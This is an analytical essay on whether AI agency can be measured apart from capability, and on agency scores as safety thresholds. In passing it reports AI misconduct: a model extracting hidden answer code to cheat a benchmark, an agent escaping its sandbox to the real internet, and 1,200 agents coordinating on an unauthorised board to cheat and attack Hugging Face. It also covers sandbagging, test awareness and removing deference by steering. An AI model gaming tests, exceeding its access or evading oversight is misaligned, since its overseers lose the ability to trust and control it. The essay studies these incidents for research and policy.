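The unknown-utility scores from CliffWorld are lower bounds, so they don't show that the agent with a four-square goal was more goal-directed than the agent with a one-square goal, even though it scored slightly higher (35.4 against 34.3).

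Other estimates aren't lower bounds. Song and colleagues train a network on two quantities, each a lower bound on some mutual information, and take the difference between the network's two outputs. The result can be too high or too low. Their estimate for invalid login details averaged −0.09 bits, although the true average can't be negative. In games small enough to calculate the exact answer, their estimates put states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Nobody can check the estimates this way on a real website, so small differences between agents there deserve little trust.

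An assessor can still rank two systems if one system's lower bound is above the other's upper bound. The firm's heating controller makes a single on-off decision, so its empowerment over that decision is at most 1 bit. If the letter-writer can reliably get four different responses from a customer by sending four different letters, its empowerment over one letter is at least 2 bits. It can then select among more outcomes with one decision than the controller can, even though its exact score is unknown. This ranking does not measure how much the outcomes matter.

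### Comparisons that hold up

The safest comparison is between two systems in the same environment, with the same variables, baseline, horizon and goal. Two heating controllers that take turns in one building during similar weather come close to meeting these conditions. Keeping the environment the same takes some care. When Song and colleagues tested agents on a copy of Reddit, a model called Qwen left the copy and browsed the real internet in 40% of its attempts. Its estimated empowerment was high partly because it was acting in a much larger environment than the researchers intended.

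Comparing one system before and after a single change is also sound, and it is often what a safety assessor needs. She could measure the letter-writer with and without the bank password, keeping everything else the same. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses this design for task scores, giving every configuration the same tasks four times and varying either the model or the harness. The repetitions matter because, as the customer-service test showed, scores can vary widely even when nothing has changed.

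Suppose the café owner could buy System D, which has all eight buttons and always plays the best song. It scores 3 bits each for empowerment, optimisation power and MEG. It equals or beats A, B and C on every measure, so it ranks above each of them whenever all the weights are positive. Among A, B and C, no system does at least as well as another on all three measures, so their order depends on the weights.

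A ranking is also more trustworthy if it stays the same under a range of reasonable frames. D still equals or beats C on every measure if the assessor records only which half of the list an outcome falls in, or if the baseline is random use of each system's own buttons. A's lead over C in optimisation power disappears with that baseline. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar check for AI systems, in which assessors test at least two models in at least two harnesses and count how often the order reverses. If an assessor tests only one harness, the ranking holds only for that harness.

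Evaluators should vary the environment too. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen as customer-service agents. On an airline's tasks, scores rose with model size (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74), but on a retailer's tasks, smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. Neither result supports a general ranking of the three models.

Readers can judge a comparison only if each score comes with enough detail about the system and the test. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that lists, among other things, a system's tools, memory, step limits, permissions and the points where a person must approve an action. *Position* adds the exact versions of the harness, environment and test data. For an agency score, the assessor should also state which outcomes she counted and how finely she distinguished them, the baseline, the horizon,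 the number of decisions, the goal or range of goals, and how much the score varied across repeated tests. She should also say whether the score is exact, an estimate or a bound.

For System C, the entry might read: "MEG of 0.28 bits out of a possible 1, for one choice between the best and worst of eight songs, with the goal of playing the better one, calculated exactly from a known policy."

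## Whether agency can be measured separately from capability

System C plays the worst song one time in five. It may pursue the owner's ranking only loosely, or it may try every time and sometimes mistake one song for the other. Its MEG is 0.28 bits in both cases, so the score combines how consistently C pursues the goal with how well it recognises songs. Researchers disagree about whether an agency index should measure these separately.

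*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* treats agency as independent of intelligence and argues that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) conflate the two. If an AI system fails to finish a customer's request, its completion rate falls by the same amount whether it gave up early or misread the request. The paper criticizes the time horizon for the same reason. Levine nevertheless uses the time horizon to track agency until someone finds a definition. The case for doing so is that steering outcomes takes competence, since a system that pursues a goal tirelessly but does everything badly will change little.

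Both sides could accept that an AI system's influence depends on what it can do and how fully it uses that ability. If every system always used its full ability, the second factor would never vary, and assessors would need only a capability score. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI systems use less than their full ability, which researchers can test.

### Comparing a model with its own best

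The main test is by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the capabilities it has for a goal it has been given, and measure it as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R$ is the score on the task, $\pi$ is the model's actual policy and $\pi_0$ is a random policy. The maximum is over the policies $\pi_c$ that the model can follow. A model that does as well as it can gets 1, and one that does no better than chance gets 0. System C tells its two songs apart 80% of the time, and chance is 50%. Its GD is $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.6$ if it is capable of getting every answer right, but 1 if 80% is the best it can do.

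A less capable model can therefore score higher. Suppose two models have to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. On average, two blocks picked at random come to 15 cm, and the tallest two come to 17.5 cm. A model that could average 17.4 cm but only averages 16.8 cm has a GD of 0.75, while a model that could average only 16.2 cm and achieves that has a GD of 1.

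The difficulty is finding out what a model could do. Everitt and colleagues split each task into smaller jobs, test the model on each job separately and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it did each job as well as it did in the separate tests. In the tower task, the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the error. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record how far off the estimate is.

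They then simulate the full task 10,000 times. Each simulation takes the blocks from a real trial, adds one of the recorded errors to each height, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and adds up their true heights. For example, blocks of 9, 8.5 and 8 cm with errors of −0.6, +0.1 and +0.5 cm would seem to be 8.4, 8.6 and 8.5 cm. The simulated model would pick the second and third blocks and build a tower of 16.5 cm instead of 17.5 cm. Because the prediction already includes the effect of poor measuring, that effect isn't counted as a lack of effort.

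| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same three, and building a specified pair of towers |
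| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

In the third task, the environment replaces a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to a fifth of its own replies.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. All eight are now old. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because those models often made up the environment's replies.

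Most of the eight models fell short of their predicted scores. None was fully goal-directed on information gathering or the combined task, although the gaps for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were so small that they may be due to chance. The usual fault was careless measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when height estimation was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, remarked that it should probably take more readings, and then built its towers without taking any more.

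The best evidence that goal-directedness differs from capability comes from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Both could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was their only job, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task but scored very high on goal-directedness, because they did about as well as their separate skills predicted.

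The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues compared this order with two simpler signs of persistence: how readily a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, and how many readings it took when its only task was to estimate a height. Both gave a similar order, except for the Gemini models on the falling tower and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the readings. The match with the readings holds for the median number but much less for the mean. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, which raises the count without showing persistence.

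### Unused ability or a missing skill

The models' shortfall on the full task could reflect a missing capability, because measuring carefully while keeping a larger plan in mind may be a skill of its own. Everitt and colleagues tested whether the models were getting worse as the conversation grew longer. They had the Gemini models do the small jobs one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the full task. The models generally still did better than on the full task, so length explains little of the shortfall, except perhaps for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

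They also changed the instructions. On information gathering, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", especially with five blocks. Encouragement doesn't teach a model anything about blocks, so at least part of the shortfall came from the model not using ability it already had. Even with encouragement, however, it stayed far below its predicted score, and the sceptic can still attribute the rest of the shortfall to a lack of ability.

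The method can also overstate goal-directedness, because it assumes that a model does its best on the small jobs. If a model is equally careless everywhere, its large errors on those jobs will lower its predicted score, and it will seem fully goal-directed. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, where a model might do badly on purpose to hide what it can do.

The score covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be consistently pursuing brevity. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to people saving energy while they work.

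Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method could in theory handle their example of a stone that craves cheese, because it compares a system only with what that system can do. But the stone's best possible performance equals its random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero. An undefined score is still better than zero here, because the test provides no information about what the stone would do if it could move.

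*Just Do It!?* (2025) reports the opposite combination, strong pursuit with little ability, in AI agents that operate a computer. It measures how often an agent intends to press on with a task regardless of whether the task is feasible or safe, and how often the agent completes the undesirable behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, showed the intention in 84.4% of cases but completed the behaviour in only 21.1%. For another small model, LLaMA-3.2-11B, the figures were 88.8% and 17.7%. Both intention rates were above the 80.8% average for all the models, so an assessor who looked only at completion would conclude that the small models were safer when they were merely less competent. However, the intention rate also depends on capability, because a small model may press on only because it fails to notice that anything is wrong.

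### Wrong moves and wrong maps

Arghal and colleagues account for capability differently. They check GPT-OSS-20B's wrong moves against the map of the grid that they decoded from the model's activity.

The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. The researchers used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and ran the model ten times on each. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route to the goal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The figure was 100% in grids without inner walls and 66.6% in mazes with only one route. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A system would behave this way if it pursued the goal as well as it could and found some grids harder than others. A system that tended to give up on difficult routes might also produce these figures.

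The decoded maps help to separate these explanations, but only in some grids. Overall, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. The share was 88.4% in grids with few walls, which is hard to explain by luck, but only 37.4% in the mazes. Only one direction is right at any point in a maze, so even an unrelated map would agree with a wrong move about one time in four. The decoded maps explain the smallest share of mistakes in the mazes, where the model made the most.

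The decoded maps accounted for 82.5% of all the model's moves, slightly fewer than the real grids did (about 87%). Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced each blurred location on the map to a single square. When they allowed several possible locations for the model and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grids. But allowing more locations also makes more moves count as correct, which weakens this support for their explanation.

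The model's activity also contained some information about its plans. Before the model had reasoned about its move, a probe could predict all five of its next moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning made the next move easier to decode, but made the map and the longer plans harder to decode. The researchers suggest that the model's focus narrows from the whole grid to the immediate choice as it reasons.

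The behaviour and the decoded activity therefore agree fairly well in open grids, where both indicate a system that heads for the goal using an imprecise map. They don't explain the results in mazes. Testing a single model also can't show whether goal-directedness varies among models of equal ability.

In one of the behavioural tests, when two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. About the same share of its moves were correct with the key (76.0%) as without it (74.3%), so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this tendency.

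### The time horizon as a stand-in

The time horizon makes no adjustment for ability. But a system is unlikely to finish a task that takes a skilled person eleven hours unless it keeps working towards the same goal through many steps, so a long horizon is evidence of both competence and persistence. A short horizon is harder to interpret because the system may lack either one.

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon also doesn't measure how long a system keeps working. A model could have a horizon of eleven hours and never work for more than twenty minutes.

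METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

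| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. The choice of rule also changes Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

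METR usually scores cheating as failure, which suits its purpose of measuring what a model can do within the rules of a task. This works badly for an agency index. A model that finds a hidden answer can pass in a way the designers meant to prevent, and has arguably steered the outcome more than a model that tried honestly and failed, but both score zero. Counting the cheating as success is no better, because it credits the model with many hours of skilled work it didn't do.

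An assessor would do better to choose a target first. Cheating counts as pursuing the target if the target is to pass the test, but not if it is to solve the problem as instructed. She could then report the cheating rate next to the time horizon. She would also need to state the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, since METR believes the rate depends partly on them.

### What would establish a separate property

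For an agency score to measure something other than capability, it must at least vary among equally capable systems. Scores based on task success are unlikely to do so. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.68 even for benchmarks in different categories. A new agency benchmark based on task success would probably rank models in much the same way as existing benchmarks.

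These correlations may exaggerate how much the benchmarks have in common. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost every task, which helps explain why time horizons correlate so well with other scores. Anyone testing whether agency is separate from capability should therefore compare models released at about the same time.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a statistical analysis to find one large pattern in the scores, general capability, and a much smaller second pattern that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the second pattern seemed at first to be good at agentic tasks but bad at vision, and perhaps at maths. Because the method always produces patterns that are uncorrelated with each other, this result does not show that agency is unrelated to capability.

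The way systems fail is more promising, because two systems can do equally badly for different reasons. Suppose two heating controllers are meant to keep an office at 19 degrees. One always heats it to 21, while the other is equally likely to reach 17 or 21. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first controller's error is all bias, as though it were aiming for a different temperature, and the second's is all variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of an AI model's error that comes from variance. This share changed with model size in different ways in different experiments, so consistency in making mistakes doesn't simply follow from capability.

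Different methods would also have to rank systems similarly on the property. The falling tower and the count of readings partly meet this requirement, but both come from the same laboratory and use the same blocks and eight models. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer models or compared its results with decoded maps of the same model. MEG wouldn't be a fair check because it doesn't adjust for ability.

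Finally, the score would have to predict behaviour on new tasks better than capability alone does. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, have shown something like this for other tendencies. More capability never hurts on a task, but a system can have too much or too little of a tendency. They therefore model the chance of success as a hill:

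$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

$\theta$ is the strength of the system's tendency, and success is likely when $\theta$ lies between the limits $b_l$ and $b_u$. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $a$ sets how steeply the success curve rises and falls, and $A$ scales the curve so that its peak is 1. Without the upper limit, the formula becomes the standard one for capability.

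Their example is a choice between \$10 for certain, \$30 with a probability of 50%, and \$500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option is worth the most on average (\$15, against \$10 and \$5). A reckless system will take the last option and a very cautious one will take the first, though both may be able to calculate these averages.

A score for persistence should probably also rise and then fall as a model persists more, because a model that never rebuilds a fallen tower gives up too easily and one that rebuilds it forever wastes time. Everitt and colleagues' falling-tower test treats more rebuilding as more goal-directedness, without an upper limit.

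Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. The strengths of these tendencies, estimated on one benchmark, predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. The improvement may be narrow, because *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports it for the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge, on benchmarks where half the questions can't be answered from the text provided.

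None of the four tendencies is agency. Romero and colleagues' battery, from October 2026, covers 28 tendencies. These include need for achievement, need for power and self-direction, but not goal-directedness. Each test question is labelled with the range of tendency strengths at which a system should answer correctly. When a second language model judged these ranges without seeing the labels, it matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. Nobody has yet published an AI system's scores on the full battery.

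To test whether agency can be measured separately from capability, an assessor could start with several models that are equally good at each skill needed to answer customer complaints, such as looking up an order, working out a refund and writing a polite reply. She would measure each model's goal-directedness with the blocks task, then use the scores to predict which models will check a customer's order history before replying. If the blocks scores don't improve on predictions made from the separate skills, she has no reason to measure goal-directedness separately from capability.

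## Agency scores as safety thresholds

Companies already sell AI agents, so regulators may have to act before researchers settle whether agency is separate from capability. An agency threshold is a score above which a rule requires testing, restriction or a halt. Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph propose several such rules in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (September 2025).

Supporters of agency thresholds point out that AI systems in tests have deceived people and resisted shutdown, and they attribute this behaviour to the systems' agency. If they are right, a regulator could limit agency rather than capability, which could let a hospital use a very capable system with its agency set low. Limiting capability would lose many of the systems' benefits and might not remove the danger.

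Boddy and Joseph divide agency into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks, whether or not the tasks call for them. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking anyone. Goal persistence is how hard it tries other methods when the first ones fail. The firm's letter-writer would show rigidity if it opened every letter with an apology, independence if it guessed a missing order number, and persistence if it searched three more databases after the first one crashed.

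### Agency sliders

Boddy and Joseph would measure these dimensions by applying linear probes to a language model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that make the sum high when the model shows some trait and low when it doesn't. The idea comes from an earlier dashboard for chatbots, which used probes to display a model's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social class, and let the user change them.

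To build a slider for persistence, researchers would run a model through scenarios with many steps, record its activations and train two probes. A reader probe gives the score. A control probe gives a direction $v_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, and software adds a multiple of it to the activations $h_\ell$ while the model works:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The researchers choose the layers where this push changes the model most in separate tests. An operator then sets the slider to a target between −1 and 1, and a controller adjusts the push's strength $\alpha$ until the reader probe reaches the target. The firm's heating controller works the same way, with the reader probe as the thermometer and $\alpha$ as the boiler. A push of strength 1 moves the reader probe's raw output by one standard deviation of its values on a standard set of tasks.

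Operators could choose different settings for different jobs. Boddy and Joseph suggest low rigidity, low independence and high persistence for an agent that helps run critical infrastructure, and more independence for a research assistant.

Four proposed rules rely on the scores. Developers would have to test high-risk agents before release, much as banks have to pass stress tests. Policymakers would set lower score limits for more sensitive uses. Insurers would charge more to insure high-scoring agents unless developers added safeguards. Nobody could further develop or deploy a system that scored above a hard limit.

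Boddy and Joseph report no experiment and acknowledge that their approach still needs testing across different fields and kinds of agent. Nobody appears to have tested these sliders since.

### The nearest experiment

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tested something similar on one of the Qwen language models. Yap trained probes for five traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference), turned each probe into a direction, and added that direction to the model's activations. The model then worked on 50 tasks under each of 36 conditions. In every task it could search the web, run code, use files or ask the user for help.

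Without a push, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. Adding a push of strength 2 along the autonomy direction to the model's activations cut that share to 5%, and the model mostly ran code and searched the web instead. This supports the basic idea of a slider, since such a simple change made the model work much more independently.

The other results are worse for a regulator who wants three separate controls, because all five directions mainly changed whether the model asked the user or acted. The persistence direction raised the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and lowered the measure of persistence by 0.52. The deference direction should have made the model defer more, but it made the model ask the user less often.

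Yap's eagerness direction didn't behave like the volume dial to which Boddy and Joseph compare their sliders. At strength 2, the model used no tools in 58% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. At strength 3, it made more than three times its usual number of tool calls, 88% of them web searches. A strong enough push along the autonomy direction stopped the model from using tools altogether.

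An accurate probe didn't guarantee control either. The probe for risk calibration predicted its trait as well as the probe for eagerness did, but pushing along its direction only made the model ask less. Boddy and Joseph would probably reject that direction, because they select directions for their effect on behaviour. Their reader probe, which supplies the score, wouldn't have to show such an effect.

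Yap studied one model and used crude measures. For example, persistence was the number of turns the model took, and the measures of autonomy and deference were defined as opposites. The reported experiments only increased the traits, whereas regulators would usually want to reduce them. Still, the results fit a more general worry about steering, which assumes that a trait corresponds to one direction in the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links steering failures to cases where this assumption does not hold, for instance because two concepts overlap or the direction depends on the context.

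### Goals, intelligence and the means to act

Even perfect sliders would control only part of what makes a system dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three "pillars of agency". Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions through which a system can change the world. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and acting on that preference. They argue, without experimental evidence, that an AI system needs all three to escape human control, and that removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control risks.

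The claim helps Boddy and Joseph, because it implies that a system with no goals of its own would be fairly safe however clever it was. But their rules would mostly reduce goal-directedness rather than eliminate it. Suppose danger is the product of three ratings, each 0.5, which gives 0.125. If a rule halves goal-directedness to 0.25 and the developer doubles the affordances to 1, the product is still 0.125. Nobody has shown that danger follows this formula, but a developer could offset the rule in the same way under any formula in which more of one property makes up for less of another.

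Bengio and colleagues seem to recognise this. They propose a "Scientist AI" that only estimates how probable answers are, and they restrict its affordances as well as its goals. They explain that agency comes in degrees and that safety measures need backups.

None of Boddy and Joseph's dimensions measures affordances, so the letter-writer could get the same three scores with or without the bank password. Boddy and Joseph call agency a risk at any level, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that agency is dangerous only in combination with other capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that autonomy's effect on safety depends on which actions are available and what happens when the system makes a mistake. The password example supports the latter two views. A rule based on agency scores should at least set a separate limit on what the system can reach.

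The goal can also come from outside the model. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and having other software carry out the answers. Probes inside the model might then detect no goal, even though the whole system was pursuing one. The claim about the three pillars also concerns loss of control, not misuse, and a model without goals could still help a person design a weapon.

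### Where to put the cut-off

Governments can set speed limits using data on how often drivers crash at different speeds, but no comparable data link agency scores to harm. This gap would affect insurers most, because they set premiums from records of past losses.

The closest large set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic had its model Claude rate the autonomy and risk of nearly a million actions by customer-built agents, each on a scale from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions.

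| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

A threshold of 7 for autonomy would flag the top two groups and pass the bottom two, which were rated riskier. Anthropic picked these groups as extremes, so they don't show how autonomy and risk are related overall. The risk ratings are also a model's guesses about what could go wrong, and some of the actions may have been simulations. But the table is enough to show that autonomy alone can't be used to measure risk.

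A cut-off also needs a meaningful unit. Boddy and Joseph compare their ceilings to emission standards and limits on nuclear material, which use physical quantities with known effects. A standard deviation on a set of tasks does not correspond to a known effect. It will be a small change in behaviour if the tasks are all easy, because a model's persistence will hardly vary, but a large one if they range from trivial to nearly impossible. A ceiling of +1 could therefore be strict or lax depending on the choice of tasks. Boddy and Joseph expect the unit to mean the same thing for every model, but they give no evidence for this, and comparing scores across systems is difficult even with better units.

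A regulator could avoid the problem by ranking systems and examining the top 5% each year, which requires only an ordinal scale. But this would flag 5% of systems even in a year when all of them were safe or all of them were dangerous.

### Few of the flagged systems are dangerous

Even a score that predicts harm well can make a poor basis for a ban if dangerous systems are rare. Suppose that 1 system in 100 is dangerous, and that a threshold flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it flags 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones. The share of flagged systems that are dangerous is

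$$\frac{9}{9+99} \approx 8\%$$

If the threshold triggered a ban, regulators would block 11 safe systems for every dangerous one, and one dangerous system would still reach the market. If only 1 system in 10,000 were dangerous, they would block more than 1,000 safe systems for every dangerous one.

Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that a high score may trigger scrutiny instead of a ban. In the example, regulators would closely examine 108 systems instead of 1,000, and a reliable examination would find nine of the ten dangerous ones. A second test would help even if it were no more accurate than the first. If the two tests' errors were unrelated, about 45% of the systems flagged by both would be dangerous. Insurers could also use the same weak score, because a flagged system would be about 74 times as likely to be dangerous as one that passed.

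Mandatory testing is therefore the easiest of the four rules to defend, and the hard ceiling is the hardest. The reply holds only if examiners have some other test, since rechecking the same score would repeat the same mistakes. It also depends on knowing the error rates, but the figures in the example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any agency index.

### Lower scores without lower risk

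Error rates can also change once a rule depends on the score. Goodhart's law holds that when people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a story, probably untrue, about a nail factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails to meet a quota for number, then enormous, equally useless ones when the quota changed to weight.

The maker of the letter-writing software could lower the software's score for independent operation by having it ask the clerk to confirm every step. After a few days, the clerk would click "yes" without reading, and the software would have as much influence as before. Customers can also loosen restrictions after a product has passed its test. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without their approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users who had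 completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Boddy and Joseph argue that probes are harder to fool than behavioural tests, because a deceptive model can control its answers more easily than its activations. This seems to be an advantage against a model that behaves well only while people watch. It helps less against a developer who trains the model until the probe gives a low reading, since training can change the activations without changing the behaviour the regulator cares about.

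The sliders have a similar weakness, because the controller aims at the probe's reading. If the reader probe has picked up something that usually accompanies persistence but doesn't cause it, as Yap's probe for risk calibration seems to have done for its trait, the controller will bring the reading to the target, but the model may persist as much as before. Similarly, a heating controller with its thermometer next to the radiator will show 19 degrees in a freezing office. An inspector could discover the problem by testing the model's behaviour, but the sliders were supposed to make her less dependent on such tests.

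Yap warns that someone could also use the same directions to switch off a model's tendency to defer to people. This requires access to the model's activations. The operator of a slider necessarily has that access, and so does anyone who runs an openly available model.

### Low scores from narrow tests

A system can score low without hiding anything if testers measure it on the wrong tasks. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) measured habits such as how often an agent returns to planning after carrying out a step. For ten of these habits, reliability between two halves of the same task was 0.87 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but consistency from one task to another was only 0.50 to 0.65. All ten had passed the study's checks for stability, so less stable habits presumably carry over even less well. A precise score for the letter-writer's persistence with refund letters may therefore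 be a poor predictor of its persistence when a database refuses it access.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Probes help only if the model is computing something relevant during the test. If the test gives it no occasion to pursue some goal, its activations may contain no trace of that goal.

Testing actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. Looking up an address, drafting a message and sending it may each be low-risk, even if together they amount to fraud. Anthropic rated single actions because it can't reliably tell which requests come from the same customer's agent.

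Boddy and Joseph don't claim that their three dimensions are enough. A regulator could treat a high score as a reason to examine a system without exempting systems because they score low. The 90% detection rate in the earlier example would be far too high if the testers had measured the wrong traits.

### Many agents below the threshold

Regulators who test one agent at a time can also miss what many agents do together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises and reported on the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

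According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate, supposedly isolated environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined the attack that grew out of this, most commonly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. One agent set up the board, another directed much of the work on cheating, and hundreds adopted an attack method within hours after one agent devised it.

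The investigators report no agency scores, so nobody can say which agents a threshold would have flagged. They call the main model involved "highly-persistent", and a persistence score might well have flagged it before the attack, so the incident doesn't show that scores for single agents are useless. But scoring each agent alone would not have revealed that the agents could communicate, and they could hardly have shared methods so quickly without the board.

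An agent that controls one on-off switch has 1 bit of empowerment, well below a safety ceiling of 10 bits. If 1,200 such agents can coordinate, they can set the switches in any of $2^{1200}$ combinations, so the group has 1,200 bits of empowerment.

Agents can also steer outcomes together without communicating. If a thousand shops use the same AI system to write to customers and it is slightly stingy with refunds, customers will lose a lot of money in total, though no single shop's figures will look unusual.

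An assessor could score the group as one system, but only if she knew it existed. OpenAI hadn't designed the 1,200 agents to work together, so there was no group to assess before the test began. But according to an OpenAI presentation that Greenblatt cites, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Monitoring the links between agents would probably have given more warning than a lower ceiling on each agent's score.

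### The thresholds developers already use

The thresholds that AI developers apply in 2026 mostly concern a model's capabilities in specific fields. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry, where a model could help cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Loss of control comes closest to the concerns behind an agency index, but it is a kind of outcome, not a property that one could measure directly in a model.

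OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned training run, and had stopped many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity until they could meet a tougher security standard. The threshold wasn't the only cause, since the attack on Hugging Face had added to the pressure. In September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that Astra had crossed the threshold and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

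Crossing the threshold led to conditions on how OpenAI could develop and release the model rather than a permanent ban. Defenders of agency thresholds would want theirs to work the same way, although in this case OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether its own model had crossed it.

Capability thresholds have a clearer connection to harm than agency scores do. An evaluator can test whether a model is able to break into a well-defended network, and the danger of a model that can is clear. But the test doesn't show whether the model would do the same thing unasked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the skill to do it, but the worrying part was that nobody had given them that target. An agency score could be useful if it predicted such behaviour better than capability does, but no one has yet shown this.

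*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests "autonomy certificates" based on its five levels of user involvement. The levels describe a product's design, so an inspector could check much of a certificate without probes, but she would learn little from it about how the model tends to behave within that design.

### Tracking what people still decide

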